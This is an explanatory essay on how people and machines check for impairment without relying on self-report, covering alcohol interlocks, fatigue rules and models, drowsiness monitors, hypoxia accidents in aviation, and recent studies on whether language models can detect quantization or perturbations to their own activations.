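A roadside test comes after the driver has decided that he can drive, but an ignition interlock, a breathalyser wired to the car, tests him before he sets off. The engine will not start unless his reading is below a set level, often around 0.02. Most devices also require further breaths during the journey, so having a sober friend start the car is not enough. Courts and licensing authorities mainly impose interlocks on people with drink-driving convictions, for whom the device replaces self-assessment.

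NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, describes interlocks as proven to work for convicted drivers. A review by Elder and colleagues (2011) found that interlocks typically cut repeat arrests by about two-thirds while installed. After the devices were removed, drivers reoffended about as often as offenders who had not had them. Apparently, months of immediate feedback on their BAC had not made them better at judging it, or had not made them care more about the result.

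American interlocks have blocked more than 5.7 million attempts to drive, according to *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026), a release from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD). Walford (2026), in *In-Car Breathalyzers Have Stopped 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts*, puts the figure for 2025 alone at more than 336,000. One person may try several times in an evening, so these are not all separate journeys, and some drivers will have found another car. But all of these drivers had good reason to know the car would test them, so they either thought they would pass or considered it worth a try.

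### Alcohol detection in every new car

In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require all new passenger cars to have technology that detects impaired drivers and stops or limits the car. The system must either measure whether the driver's BAC is at least 0.08 or infer impairment from how the person is driving. Either way, it must be passive, meaning the driver does not have to do anything, such as blow into a tube.

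NHTSA missed the November 2024 deadline for a final rule. In February 2026 it told Congress that it had not issued one and gave no date for doing so. It has worked with carmakers since 2008 on sensors that would detect alcohol in the air around the driver or through the skin of a finger, but no car in production can passively measure whether a driver is at 0.08. Cameras that watch the driver are becoming common, but most of them look for drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness.

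The main obstacle is that sober trips far outnumber drunk ones, so even a low error rate would stop many sober drivers. The same problem undermines the roadside cannabis tests, on a much smaller scale. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion car trips a year in the United States and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving, or about one trip in 1,800. A system that was right 99.9% of the time for both drunk and sober drivers would catch nearly all of the 127 million, but it would also stop about 227 million sober trips, so almost two out of three drivers it stopped would be sober. NHTSA puts the number of errors at "millions to tens of millions" a year but doesn't show how it arrived at that range.

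In practice, a slightly inaccurate alcohol sensor will mostly misjudge people close to 0.08, and should rarely mistake someone with no alcohol in their blood for a drunk driver. A system that infers impairment from steering or eye movements can make that mistake more easily, because sober people may also swerve or stare. The count of drunk trips is also uncertain. It comes from a survey that asks people how often they have driven after having perhaps too much to drink, so the case for replacing drivers' judgement relies partly on drivers' own reports.

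NHTSA also has to decide what the car should do when the system detects impairment. Refusing to start is fairly safe, but stopping in a traffic lane halfway through a journey could cause a crash.

Congress has since wavered on the requirement. *Killswitch Engage* (Molina, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to block its funding. In June the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 for a transport funding bill with a similar amendment, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch'* (2026). The amendment would let the government study the technology instead, according to MADD (2026), which opposes the change. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), an opinion column critical of the requirement, notes that NHTSA had not formally proposed a rule by late October. Once NHTSA issues a rule, carmakers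 would have two to three years to comply, the Star-Telegram reports.

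## What is used in place of self-report for fatigue and lack of oxygen?

Police can measure the alcohol in a driver's breath, but lack of sleep leaves no comparable substance to measure. Employers and regulators have to infer fatigue from indirect evidence, such as how long people have been at work, when they last slept, how fast they press a button or how steadily they steer. Lack of oxygen is easier to measure, because instruments can read cabin air pressure and the oxygen in a pilot's blood. But the pilot usually still has to notice the reading and act on it, possibly while short of oxygen.

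### Limits on duty hours

The simplest substitute for self-report is a limit on working hours. The FAA's *14 CFR Part 117*, which covers American passenger airlines, limits pilots' flight and duty time and sets minimum rest periods. A two-pilot crew may be on duty for up to 14 hours if it starts between 7 a.m. and noon, but only 9 if it starts between midnight and 4 a.m. Other things being equal, fatigue is most likely and most severe between 2 and 6 a.m., according to the FAA's *Clarification of fitness for duty standards under 14 C.F.R. § 117.5*.

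Some evidence that shorter hours help comes from hospitals. *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* (Kayser, Puig and Estepp, 2022) cites a study in which junior doctors who worked about 85 hours a week had twice as many attentional failures as those who worked about 65.

Limits on working hours give people time to sleep but don't ensure that they do. A pilot who spends a rest period looking after a sick child will report for work exhausted but within the legal limits.

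### Predicting alertness from sleep history

Mathematical models try to do better by calculating how alert people should be from when they slept. Many build on the two-process model, which combines the body clock with a pressure to sleep that builds up during waking and falls during sleep. On a scale from 0 to 1, with typical values for the speed of each change, the pressure is:

- after t hours awake: 1 − (1 − pressure on waking) × e^(−t/18.2)
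- after t hours asleep: pressure at bedtime × e^(−t/4.2)

By these formulas, a man who always sleeps 8 hours wakes with a sleep pressure of 0.09. If he cuts his sleep to 6 hours, he wakes with a pressure of 0.16 after the first short night, and this hardly changes however many short nights follow. People's sleepiness ratings showed a similar pattern over two weeks of short nights, but their lapses of attention kept increasing. Newer models therefore add a slower process that carries sleep loss over from week to week.

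An experiment with teenagers supports the idea of a slower process. In *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* (Lo, Ang and colleagues, 2022), 28 teenagers had 5 hours in bed for five nights, then 9 hours for two nights, then 5 hours again for three. Their lapses on the PVT rose by 1.8 a day in the first week and by 4.8 a day in the second. Another 29 teenagers, who had 6.5 hours in bed on the short nights, deteriorated at about the same rate in both weeks. After severe sleep loss, a weekend of long nights may therefore leave people more vulnerable to further sleep loss than they were at the start.

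Fatigue models require data on when people slept, but not people's judgments of how they feel. Workers report their sleep times themselves unless they wear a motion sensor at night.

### One limit for people who differ

Duty limits and most fatigue models don't account for differences between people. To measure these differences, sleep researchers kept 21 healthy adults awake for 36 hours on three occasions, at least two weeks apart. Participants spent 12 hours a night in bed in the week before two of the sessions, and 6 hours a night in the week before the other.

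Across the two sessions that followed long nights, stable differences between people accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in PVT lapses. Those who lapsed often in one session tended to do so in the other. Someone one standard deviation worse than average had about 19 more lapses in a 20-minute test. Sleeping about four hours less per night in the preceding week added about 3 lapses, which was not statistically significant.

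A limit on hours awake that suits the average person will therefore be too strict for some people and too lenient for others. If the differences between people follow a bell curve, an employer who wanted 95% of staff to stay below some acceptable number of lapses would need the average person to be about 31 lapses below it. That estimate is based on people who had missed a night's sleep, and the differences would be smaller after an ordinary working day.

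People who are vulnerable may not know that they are. Participants also rated their sleepiness, fatigue, mood, effort and performance. Those who rated themselves badly on one scale tended to do so on the others, but they were not reliably the people with the most lapses. Even their ratings of their own performance were related mainly to how sleepy they felt. Some of this mismatch may arise because people use rating scales differently, and the study had only 21 participants, too few to establish the pattern firmly.

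Employers can't easily pick out vulnerable people in advance either. In the experiment by Lo and colleagues, teenagers who had more lapses when rested deteriorated faster in the first week of short nights. But in the second week, the decline sped up most in those who had fewer lapses when rested.

### Testing people before work

A performance test before a shift avoids this problem, because an employer can compare each worker with their own normal results. The PVT is well suited to this. In nine people who were sleeping normally, Dorrian and colleagues found that individual differences in lapse counts were very stable from day to day.

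Researchers sometimes extend the test from ten minutes to twenty to detect milder sleepiness. Employers would prefer something shorter, but a short test leaves less time for attention to lapse, and tired people can often perform well for a few minutes. The choice of task also matters, because someone about to nod off could pass a quick mental puzzle. In the 36-hour experiment, the people who did badly at arithmetic and memory tasks were not necessarily those whose attention lapsed.

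A test also measures performance only at the time someone takes it. Bermudez and colleagues found that people who are short of sleep can react normally during their best hours, so a night worker could pass a test at the start of a shift at 10 p.m. and be unfit by 4 a.m. A model can allow for the change in body clock, so the two methods work better together. Laboratory studies show that the PVT detects sleep loss, but they don't prove that a short check before work prevents accidents.

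### Drowsiness monitors in cars

A monitor in the car can check for drowsiness throughout a journey. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets out how manufacturers must test the drowsiness warnings that EU law requires in new cars, vans, lorries and buses capable of more than 70 km/h. The warnings must be based mainly on how the person drives. For example, drowsy drivers make fewer small steering corrections and more large, sudden ones, and they weave more within their lane.

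To get approval, a manufacturer must show that its system recognises drowsy people, and the standard for drowsiness is self-report. At least ten volunteers learn to use the KSS, then drive on a road or in a simulator and rate themselves about every five minutes once they start to feel sleepy. The system must warn them at a rating of 8 ("sleepy, some effort to keep awake") or above. Manufacturers may instead measure brain activity or eyelid closure, or have at least three sleep experts rate videos of the drivers, but they must show that their threshold is equivalent to a KSS rating of 8.

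To pass, the system has to detect, on average, more than 40% of the episodes in which drivers become drowsy, or 35% if the test takes place on an open road. A manufacturer can also qualify by showing statistically that detection is above 20% for nearly all drivers. The European Commission justifies these levels on the grounds that the measurement is indirect, drowsy people differ from one another and the technology is immature. It sets no numerical limit on false alarms. A system that misses more than half of all drowsy episodes can therefore pass, so a driver who gets no warning can't conclude that he is alert.

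Optalert's *How to Validate a Driver Drowsiness Detection System* argues that the KSS measures the wrong thing and that manufacturers should test their systems against driver impairment instead. Optalert sells a competing measure of drowsiness, but the objection has some merit. After two weeks of short nights, a driver might rate himself 6 while his steering deteriorates. If the system warned him, the test would not count the warning as correct, because he has to rate himself 7 or higher either just before or just after it.

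Still, the KSS is a reasonable reference for an approval test. In the French motorway experiment, drivers who felt sleepier later crossed the line more often. Volunteers in an approval test also have nothing to lose by admitting that they are sleepy, and someone repeatedly asks them how sleepy they feel.

Measuring a driver's eyes still leaves it uncertain whether the driver is tired. Kayser and colleagues point out that people blink more when they are tired, but also when the road gets simpler or they have less to think about. All three may be true at once on an empty motorway.

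### Pilots who certify themselves

American airlines still ask pilots whether they are fit to fly. The FAA's *14 CFR 117.5* (2012) requires each pilot to state before a flight that he or she is fit for duty. An FAA legal letter (2015) adds that pilots must do this in writing before every flight in a duty period.

A correspondent asked the FAA whether a pilot who would be awake for 18 hours by the end of a flight could sign. The FAA replied that the rule sets no maximum time awake, even at 24 hours. The agency knew of no objective, science-based standard for measuring fatigue, so each pilot has to decide, considering the hours awake and "self-knowledge (or lack of self-knowledge)" of how they react to fatigue. The FAA expects compulsory training to improve these judgements. Training can teach pilots to reason from the time of day and the hours since they last slept, which is safer than going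 by how they feel. Whether training can teach them how well they themselves cope with lost sleep is less clear, since the people in the 36-hour experiment seemed to know little about that.

Under FAA guidance, an airline must replace a pilot who reports being too tired to continue. A pilot who claims to be fit must still stay within the duty limits. This difference makes sense because pilots usually have more to gain by claiming to be fit than by admitting they are tired.

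People might hide their sleepiness when their driving licence is at stake. *Self-reported sleepiness in the context of fitness-to-drive* (Ayeni, Beghal and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 122 patients at a London sleep clinic. Patients filled in the Epworth Sleepiness Scale before seeing a doctor, then again after the researchers told them that the driving licence agency might use such answers to decide whether they could drive.

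The median score was 8 both times. Seven of the 39 patients who first scored as excessively sleepy no longer did, while four of the other 83 now did, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

This is only weak evidence that patients answer honestly. To hide their sleepiness the second time, they would have had to contradict what they had told the same clinic less than an hour earlier. Some may already have known about the agency when they first answered, and 28 of the patients had no licence to lose. Ayeni and colleagues also had no objective measure of sleepiness, so the patients could have been wrong both times. The results may not apply to pilots, who can lose their livelihood if they lose their medical certificate.

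### Masks, oximeters and alarms

Rules on oxygen use are based on altitude, not on how the pilot feels. In the United States, pilots must use oxygen if they spend more than 30 minutes at a cabin altitude above 12,500 feet, and at all times above 14,000 feet. Cabin altitude is the altitude at which the outside air has the same pressure as the air in the cabin, so in a pressurised aircraft it is much lower than the aircraft's actual altitude.

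Such a rule makes some pilots wear a mask when they could manage without one. In *Mild Normobaric Hypoxia Exposure for Human-Autonomy System Testing*, by Stephens, Kennedy and colleagues, professional pilots breathed air equivalent to that at 15,000 feet for ten minutes at a time. Their scores did not drop significantly on mental tests or in a flight simulator. The researchers report that the pilots found the simulated flight more demanding, but the published test statistics do not match the published p-values. When the p-values are recalculated from those statistics, only the changes in the pilots' ratings of their frustration and their own performance are significant. However, ten minutes is a short exposure, and wearing a mask unnecessarily has little downside.

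A rule requiring oxygen above a set altitude protects pilots only if they follow it. Aerossurance's *Flight Crew Incapacitation* describes the 2018 crash of a survey aircraft in Alberta. The pilot had a working portable oxygen supply but did not use it continuously above 13,000 feet, although Canadian rules required this. Investigators concluded that the pilot had probably become hypoxic.

A pulse oximeter measures an individual pilot's oxygen saturation. It shines red and infrared light through a fingertip and calculates saturation from how much of each the blood absorbs. A pilot who puts on an oxygen mask when the reading falls to 90% does so well before most pilots would notice symptoms. But the pilot has to look at the device and remember what the number means. At 25,000 feet, saturation can drop so fast that the pilot may not look in time.

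An alarm works even if the pilot forgets to check. Airliners typically sound one when the cabin altitude passes about 10,000 feet, while most people can still think clearly. The AAIB, which investigates air accidents in Britain, describes a case on a Boeing 737 approaching Edinburgh in May 2025. When the alarm sounded, the pilots responded correctly without knowing the cause, putting on their masks and making an emergency descent. They discovered only after levelling off that both of the units that supply air to the cabin were switched off.

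### Helios flight 522

On 14 August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Larnaca in Cyprus for Prague, via Athens, with 115 passengers and six crew. An engineer had tested the cabin for leaks during the night, and the pressurisation switch was still set to manual when the pilots arrived. They missed it during three checks before and after take-off, so the cabin did not pressurise properly as the aircraft climbed.

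About five minutes after take-off, at 12,000 feet, the cabin-altitude horn sounded. In the air, the horn meant that the cabin altitude was too high, but the same horn was used on the ground to signal that the aircraft was not correctly set up for take-off (Albright, 2021). The captain radioed the airline to report a take-off configuration warning, which made no sense in flight, and a problem with the equipment cooling. The pilots kept climbing. At about the same time, oxygen masks dropped in the passenger cabin.

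An engineer on the ground asked the captain to confirm that the pressurisation was set to automatic. The captain did not answer, and asked where to find the circuit breakers for the cooling equipment. Radio contact ended less than eight minutes after the horn first sounded, as the aircraft passed 28,900 feet.

The autopilot levelled the aircraft off at 34,000 feet, flew it to Athens and entered a holding pattern. More than two hours after the last radio contact, the pilot of a Greek fighter saw the first officer slumped over the controls and the captain's seat empty. A man without an oxygen mask later entered the cockpit and sat in the captain's seat. The left engine ran out of fuel about a minute after that, and the right one ten minutes later. The aircraft crashed into hills about 33 km north-west of Athens International Airport, killing everyone on board.

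Hypoxia probably did not cause the first mistake. The captain misidentified the warning before the passenger masks dropped, which happens when the cabin altitude passes 14,000 feet, and pilots in several experiments flew almost normally at the cabin altitude he was at. But he then had only a few minutes to correct himself, and his ability to do so was declining. Flight Safety Foundation quotes the investigators' finding that the crew recognised neither the warnings nor the reasons for them, and that hypoxia then incapacitated the crew.

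Other 737 crews had also frequently ignored the horn, according to a Travel Weekly investigation of reports in a NASA database, summarised in IRE's *Analysis shows Boeing 737 cockpit alarm often ignored by pilots*. Pilots submit these reports voluntarily, so the reports can't be used to estimate what share of crews ignored it.

### Informing the person or acting without them

The horn on the Helios flight correctly signaled the danger, but it could only alert the pilots. With such a warning, people don't have to notice their own impairment, but they still have to interpret the warning and respond to it when they may be impaired. Other safeguards work without the person's agreement. An ignition interlock keeps the engine from starting, and a duty limit keeps the airline from assigning the flight.

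Other people can also act on a pilot's behalf, provided they do not leave the decision to the pilot. *Pilot incapacitation, loss of control and collision with terrain involving Gulfstream 695A* (2025), a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, describes a flight to map bushfires in Queensland in November 2023. The aircraft had an intermittent pressurisation fault, which the pilot had dealt with on earlier flights by descending briefly and using the emergency oxygen. Air traffic controllers lost radio contact while the aircraft was at 28,000 feet. When a controller reached the pilot by mobile phone about 50 minutes later, the pilot's speech was slow and flat.

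The controllers suspected hypoxia and broadcast instructions to use oxygen and descend to 10,000 feet. They also phoned the company's head of flying operations, who did not mention the fault. Once they were back in radio contact, the pilot told them the oxygen system was working normally, and they ended the emergency response. Over the next four minutes the pilot repeated the same clearance four times, speaking more and more slowly. The controllers did not suspect hypoxia again. When they next called, about 18 minutes later, the pilot no longer answered. The aircraft crashed, killing the pilot and two camera operators.

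The pilot's voice gave the controllers independent evidence of impairment, but they relied on the pilot's own assurance instead. According to the ATSB, their hypoxia checklist did not explain when it was safe to stand down. If a rule had required the aircraft to descend first, the controllers would not have needed the pilot's opinion.

Some aircraft can now begin an emergency descent without pilot input. On the Airbus A350, for example, the autopilot can do this if the cabin loses pressure and nobody responds to the alarm. Stephens and colleagues at NASA want to go further, with automation that monitors pilots' mental and physical state and intervenes when it detects impairment.

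Cars are changing in the same way, but more slowly. Drivers in Europe can switch off drowsiness warnings, but the warnings come back on the next time the car starts. Euro NCAP (2022), which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, scores systems separately for warning a drowsy, sleeping or unresponsive driver and for intervening.

Automatic action is easier to justify when a sensor measures the hazard directly. A pressure sensor shows that the cabin air is too thin for anyone to breathe safely for long, so an aircraft can descend without checking whether its pilots are impaired. A drowsiness monitor, however, relies on indirect evidence such as the driver's steering, which might be erratic for other reasons.

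## Can a language model tell when its own computation is degraded?

Researchers can look inside an impaired language model and see what has changed, which nobody can do with a tired driver. If a model's weights are public, researchers can damage a copy in a chosen way, ask it and an intact copy the same question, and record every number each computes while answering. Six studies from 2026 used this access to test whether models can report a disturbance in their own computation or output.

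### Activations, quantization and linear probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, usually several thousand, and passes the list through dozens of layers, each of which changes it. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, and they differ for every text. The weights, which determine how each layer changes the activations, stay the same after training. The model uses the final activations to calculate how probable each possible next token is.

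Developers typically store each weight in 16 bits. Quantization stores it in fewer, which makes the model smaller and cheaper to run. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so quantization methods divide the weights into groups, often of 128, and choose a separate scale for each group. If one group's scale allows the values −0.8, −0.7 and so on up to 0.7, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2 and a weight of 0.266 becomes 0.3. Nearly every weight ends up slightly wrong, and the errors carry over into all the activations. Eight bits allow 256 values, so the errors are about a sixteenth as large.

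A linear probe tests whether a model's activations contain particular information, such as whether the model is quantized. Researchers run the same prompts through the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a model and record the activations at one layer. For each version, the probe multiplies each activation by a coefficient and adds up the results to get a score. Training adjusts the coefficients until the correct version usually gets the highest score, and the researchers then test the probe on new prompts. If it does much better than guessing, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but this does not show that the model uses it. Similarly, electrodes can pick up a signal of an error in a person who is unaware of the error.

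### Quantized models that could not say so

In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) tested four models with 8 to 32 billion weights, each in a 16-bit version and several 8-bit and 4-bit versions. They asked the models whether anything inside them had been modified, whether their weights had been quantized, and whether those weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits. They asked each question in 240 wordings, and the models had to answer without reasoning first.

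The 8-bit versions gave much the same answers as the 16-bit originals. Most of them were hardly impaired, so their similar answers do not show that they failed to notice an impairment. On MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult exam questions, all but one of the 8-bit versions scored within half a point of the original. The exception, a version of Gemma-3-27B, lost 18.8 points.

The 4-bit versions were more often impaired, but by very different amounts:

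| Model | MMLU-Pro score at 16 bits | Average change at 4 bits | Worst 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.6 | −1.3 | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0 | −4.6 | −6.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2 | −11.0 | −25.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.1 | −15.7 | −43.3 |

The models' answers did not follow this pattern. Qwen3-8B, whose scores had dropped the least, answered more often at 4 bits that it was quantized. Qwen3-32B, whose scores had dropped the most on average, answered much as before. Izawa and colleagues suspect that severe damage disturbed some models' answers without making the models aware of it. That explanation fits Qwen3-8B poorly, since its scores had barely changed.

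People with anosognosia sometimes become aware of their disability when they watch a video of themselves, which can show, for example, an arm that does not move. The researchers tried something similar by putting a model's own answer to an earlier question into the conversation before asking about its condition. This brought no consistent improvement, probably because a quantized model's text usually reads like any other text. The researchers also had the intact model read text written by all three versions and trained a probe on its activations to identify the writer. The probe was right less than 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

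Training the intact models to recognise quantized text helped mainly when they could compare texts. They still identified which version had produced a single text only 35–39% of the time. When shown all three versions' answers to the same question, they picked out the 4-bit text more than 85% of the time but could not reliably distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit text.

The three versions of a model were far easier to tell apart by their activations than by their text. When all three read identical prompts, a probe could distinguish them almost perfectly from the first quantized layer onwards. The researchers therefore trained a small set of extra weights, shared by all three versions, to answer the question about bits. Each version then answered correctly every time. Training did not help in a control with three identical 16-bit copies, so the correct answers must have depended on differences in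 the activations.

However, the trained models had learned only to match a few particular patterns in their activations with the right labels, not to recognise quantization in general. When the researchers quantized a model by a method not used in training, its 8-bit version always answered "16-bit". Accuracy fell sharply even when they used the same method with a different group size. Such matching is of little use for warning about problems nobody has anticipated.

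### When the damage shows in the text

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, tested how models respond to obvious damage in the text itself. Each time a model wrote "the" while answering a simple factual question, a program immediately replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "canoe", and the model had to continue from the altered text. Cetoli tested 19 models on 100 questions with 101 different replacements, and had three of those models judge all the replies by majority vote.

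Between 62% and 97% of a model's replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the out-of-place word. Between 12% and 48% still contained the correct answer. Models remarked that a word was out of place between 1% and 46% of the time, but said that a word had been substituted in fewer than one reply in a thousand.

Models that did remark on the word usually gave an innocent explanation. One apologised for writing "Rowboat" and explained what it had meant to write. Another attributed the word to a typing error by the user. When asked for the capital of Australia, Gemma 4 31B wrote "Canoeberra" and then corrected itself to Canberra. One of the 101 replacements Cetoli inserted was "Mandela effect", a name for false memories that many people share. Models remarked on it only slightly more often than on the others (22% of replies, compared with 16%).

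Cetoli also measured surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each word it wrote. After the replacements, average surprisal rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54. A rise of 0.54 means that the typical probability of a word fell by about 42%. Cetoli takes the rise as a sign that every model registered the interference internally. But it may show only that the text had become harder to continue, which a stray "canoe" would cause whoever put it there. The model with the largest rise, gpt-oss-20B, mentioned the odd word in only 13% of its replies.

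The benchmark also makes it hard for a model to state the true cause. Nobody asked the models whether something was wrong, and a model that tried to explain the missing "the" could not use the word in its explanation. The models' computation was also undamaged. The results are therefore better evidence about whether models notice and can explain errors in their output than about whether they can recognise their own impairment.

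### Information that does not reach the answer

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) changed a model's activations while it read a question from a standard test, and asked it whether anything in its computation had changed. Ferrara made each change at one point in the network, usually layer 16. Sham runs were the same except that Ferrara changed nothing. Without these runs, a model that always answered "yes" would appear to catch every change.

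The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model's answer points more strongly to a change in a disturbed run than in a sham run, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The two models that Ferrara tested most thoroughly scored 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of runs. That estimate is precise enough to rule out an advantage over guessing of more than 0.15 percentage points. None of the other six models did convincingly better, though two rarely gave a usable answer.

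The two main models failed in opposite ways. Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed. Mistral-7B reported a change in 95% of disturbed runs, but also in 90% of sham runs.

Yet probes trained on these models' activations distinguished disturbed runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral, where guessing would give 50%. In later layers, closer to the model's output, the probes classified all 48 test examples correctly. Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen to report such disturbances. The copy then answered correctly in all 100 sham runs and all 100 disturbed runs, which used disturbances that were not in its training data. So a model of this kind can report a change in its activations, but its ordinary training had not taught it to. The tests used the same layer and type of disturbance as the training, so the copy might have failed on other types, as the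 models trained by Izawa and colleagues did.

Two of Ferrara's other results suggest that the reports carry some information. After each answer, the models also rated their confidence. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, so an operator would learn nothing from its answers alone. But its average confidence was 0.86 in sham runs and 0.62 in disturbed ones, and its confidence separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647. This was the largest of eight such results, so some of it may be luck, but an operator who also tracked the model's confidence might learn a little.

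The models also answered differently when the activations were pushed in a random direction, a control Ferrara included. GLM-4-9B reported a change in 4 of 88 sham runs and 6 of 90 runs with the main disturbance, but in 38% of runs with the random one. Ferrara interprets this as a response to disturbance in general rather than to the specific change. That could be enough for someone who only wants to know whether a system is damaged. But the random disturbance may just have made "yes" a more likely answer to any question, and Ferrara's controls cannot rule this out.

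### Finding the disturbed sentence

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) obtained much better reports in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. They showed eight models two sentences, disturbed the activations for only one of them and asked which it was. They either used dropout, which sets a random share of the activations to zero and scales up the rest, or added random noise. Once the disturbance was strong enough, all eight models identified the right sentence about 80% of the time or more, and most did so every time.

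A model might pick the disturbed sentence whatever the question. To check, the researchers disturbed one of two sentences as before but asked something unrelated, such as which sentence was about animals. The models answered almost perfectly until the disturbance became very strong. For later experiments, the researchers used only strengths at which a model still got at least 95% of these easy questions right. For Qwen3-32B, this meant setting between 18% and 54% of the activations to zero. They also found that most models were not just picking the sentence to which they assigned a lower probability as text.

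These models could therefore report a disturbance before it stopped them from answering an easy question. By contrast, the helicopter crews on low oxygen overlooked things around them without reporting that anything was wrong. The comparison is limited because the models' performance on a harder task might have dropped much earlier.

The researchers also gave the models a single sentence and asked whether it had been disturbed. With no disturbance, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths, most models answered "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and 96% for noise. Under disturbance, the models rarely said "yes" when asked whether an English sentence was in French, so the disturbance was not just pushing them towards "yes".

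Olmo3.1-32B was one of three models that did worse with a single sentence. It almost always found the disturbed sentence in a pair, but rarely answered "yes" when it saw only one. Its developers had published versions from several stages of training, so Fornasiere and colleagues could look for the cause. After a stage of training on people's or other models' preferences between answers, the model said "no" more often to any question without a clear answer, including whether a tossed coin had landed on heads. It was no worse at telling disturbed sentences from intact ones. Researchers who study confidence in people also distinguish between being unable to notice an error and being reluctant to report one.

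*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder by using nine sentences, so guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The researchers used OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have also published versions from throughout its training. They added a fixed list of numbers, about four times as large as the activations themselves, to the activations for one sentence.

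Early in training, after 8.4 billion of several trillion tokens, the model answered correctly 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, while a probe on its activations was already right 98.3% of the time. By the end of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, the model reached 89.6% and the probe 99.1%. The model learned to answer long after the information became easy to read from its activations, and without any training to report disturbances.

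The 89.6% depended on where the disturbance entered the network. The researchers had added it at the first layer, partly because that layer gave the best answers. When they added a disturbance of the same relative size six layers later, the finished model was right only 37.7% of the time, though the probe was still right 83.1% of the time.

Rubin and colleagues also ran their test on untrained networks, whose weights are random. With a disturbance eight times as large as the activations, a probe identified the right sentence 31.5% of the time just after the list of sentences and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later. The probe could do this because the disturbance leaves traces as it passes through the network, not because the network has knowledge that it withholds from users.

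A successful probe shows that someone outside the model, with labelled examples, can extract information about whether the model is quantized. It does not show that the model itself can use this information but is unable to report it. Rubin and colleagues trained their probes on 288 labelled trials at a time, while the model had to answer without a single example. Part of the gap between what probes find and what models report therefore comes from this difference in training.

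### Why the results differ

The same kinds of model thus fail almost completely in some experiments and succeed easily in others. The experiments differed in what the researchers changed and in what they asked:

| Experiment | What changed | Question | Models' own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izawa and colleagues | All quantized weights | Modified? Quantized? How many bits? | No reliable detection |
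| Ferrara | Activations at one point in the network | Has anything changed? | As good as guessing |
| Fornasiere and colleagues, two sentences | Activations for one sentence, in every layer | Which sentence? | At least about 80% right |
| Fornasiere and colleagues, one sentence | Activations for that sentence, in every layer | Was it disturbed? | Mostly "yes" at high strengths |
| Rubin and colleagues | Activations for one of nine sentences, at one layer | Which sentence? | 37.7% or 89.6% right |

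Having something intact to compare with seems to make the biggest difference. When a disturbance affects only one of two sentences, the activations for the other provide an example of normal processing. In a quantized model, every activation has passed through rounded weights, including those for the question about its condition, and the model has no record of how it computed at 16 bits. Olmo3.1-32B could find a disturbed sentence next to an intact one but rarely reported one presented alone, partly because it was generally reluctant to say "yes". The models that Izawa and colleagues trained on text also recognised 4-bit answers far better when given them alongside the others.

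People also judge their impairment better when they have something to compare it with, as the volunteers on lorazepam and the helicopter crews did. A quantized model is more like someone who has been short of sleep for so long that they have lost their sense of what is normal, although the model never had that sense.

The form of the question matters because models can favour one answer regardless of their condition. Ferrara ran into this problem when one model always answered "no" and another nearly always answered "yes". Asking which sentence has changed avoids it. But the form of the question cannot be the whole explanation, because the question about 16, 8 or 4 bits also offered fixed options and models still failed it.

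Stronger disturbances are easier to report. In the single-sentence experiment, most models answered "yes" more often as dropout or noise increased. But the size of a disturbance doesn't reliably predict how much damage it does. At the highest strengths in Fornasiere and colleagues' later experiments, some models could still answer easy questions about a sentence after losing about half their activations for it. By contrast, rounding every weight of Qwen3-32B to 4 bits by the crudest method lowered its score on an exam by 43 points.

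Disturbances also seem easier to report if they occur early in the network. Results from Rubin and colleagues fit this pattern, as does a variation by Fornasiere and colleagues in which disturbing only the first third of the layers produced slightly better answers than disturbing all of them. An early disturbance leaves the model more layers to process its effects. Ferrara never intervened before layer 8, so models might have done better with earlier changes.

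These explanations rest largely on comparisons between studies that used different models, and no study varied all of these conditions together. A direct test would be to switch a model to 4-bit weights while it reads one of two sentences, then ask it which sentence was affected. If the model could answer correctly, its usual failure to report quantization would come mainly from having nothing to compare with. Fornasiere and colleagues list quantization among the changes they want to try next.

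### A model with a built-in gauge

A model could also have a built-in reference for comparison. Dai and Fan (2026), in *Do You Feel Dizzy?*, added one to two small models, with 1.7 and 3 billion weights, so that they could identify which of nine number formats they were running in, from 32 bits per weight down to 2. Before the change, the smaller model chose correctly 11.5% of the time, about as often as guessing would, and when it could answer freely, it denied having a numerical precision at all.

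Their method uses the rounding errors themselves. The researchers added a special token near the start of every conversation and chose the numbers that represent it so that each format would round them differently. For example, some of these numbers are one fifth of the largest number in their block. The 4-bit format stores them almost exactly, but the 3-bit format shifts them by 5% of that largest number. Many such numbers together form a distinctive pattern for each format. An added attention head, a component that copies information from one token to others, carries this pattern to every later token. The researchers designed these parts by hand, then trained 256 extra neurons in each of 24 layers to turn the pattern into an answer. They did not change the model's original weights.

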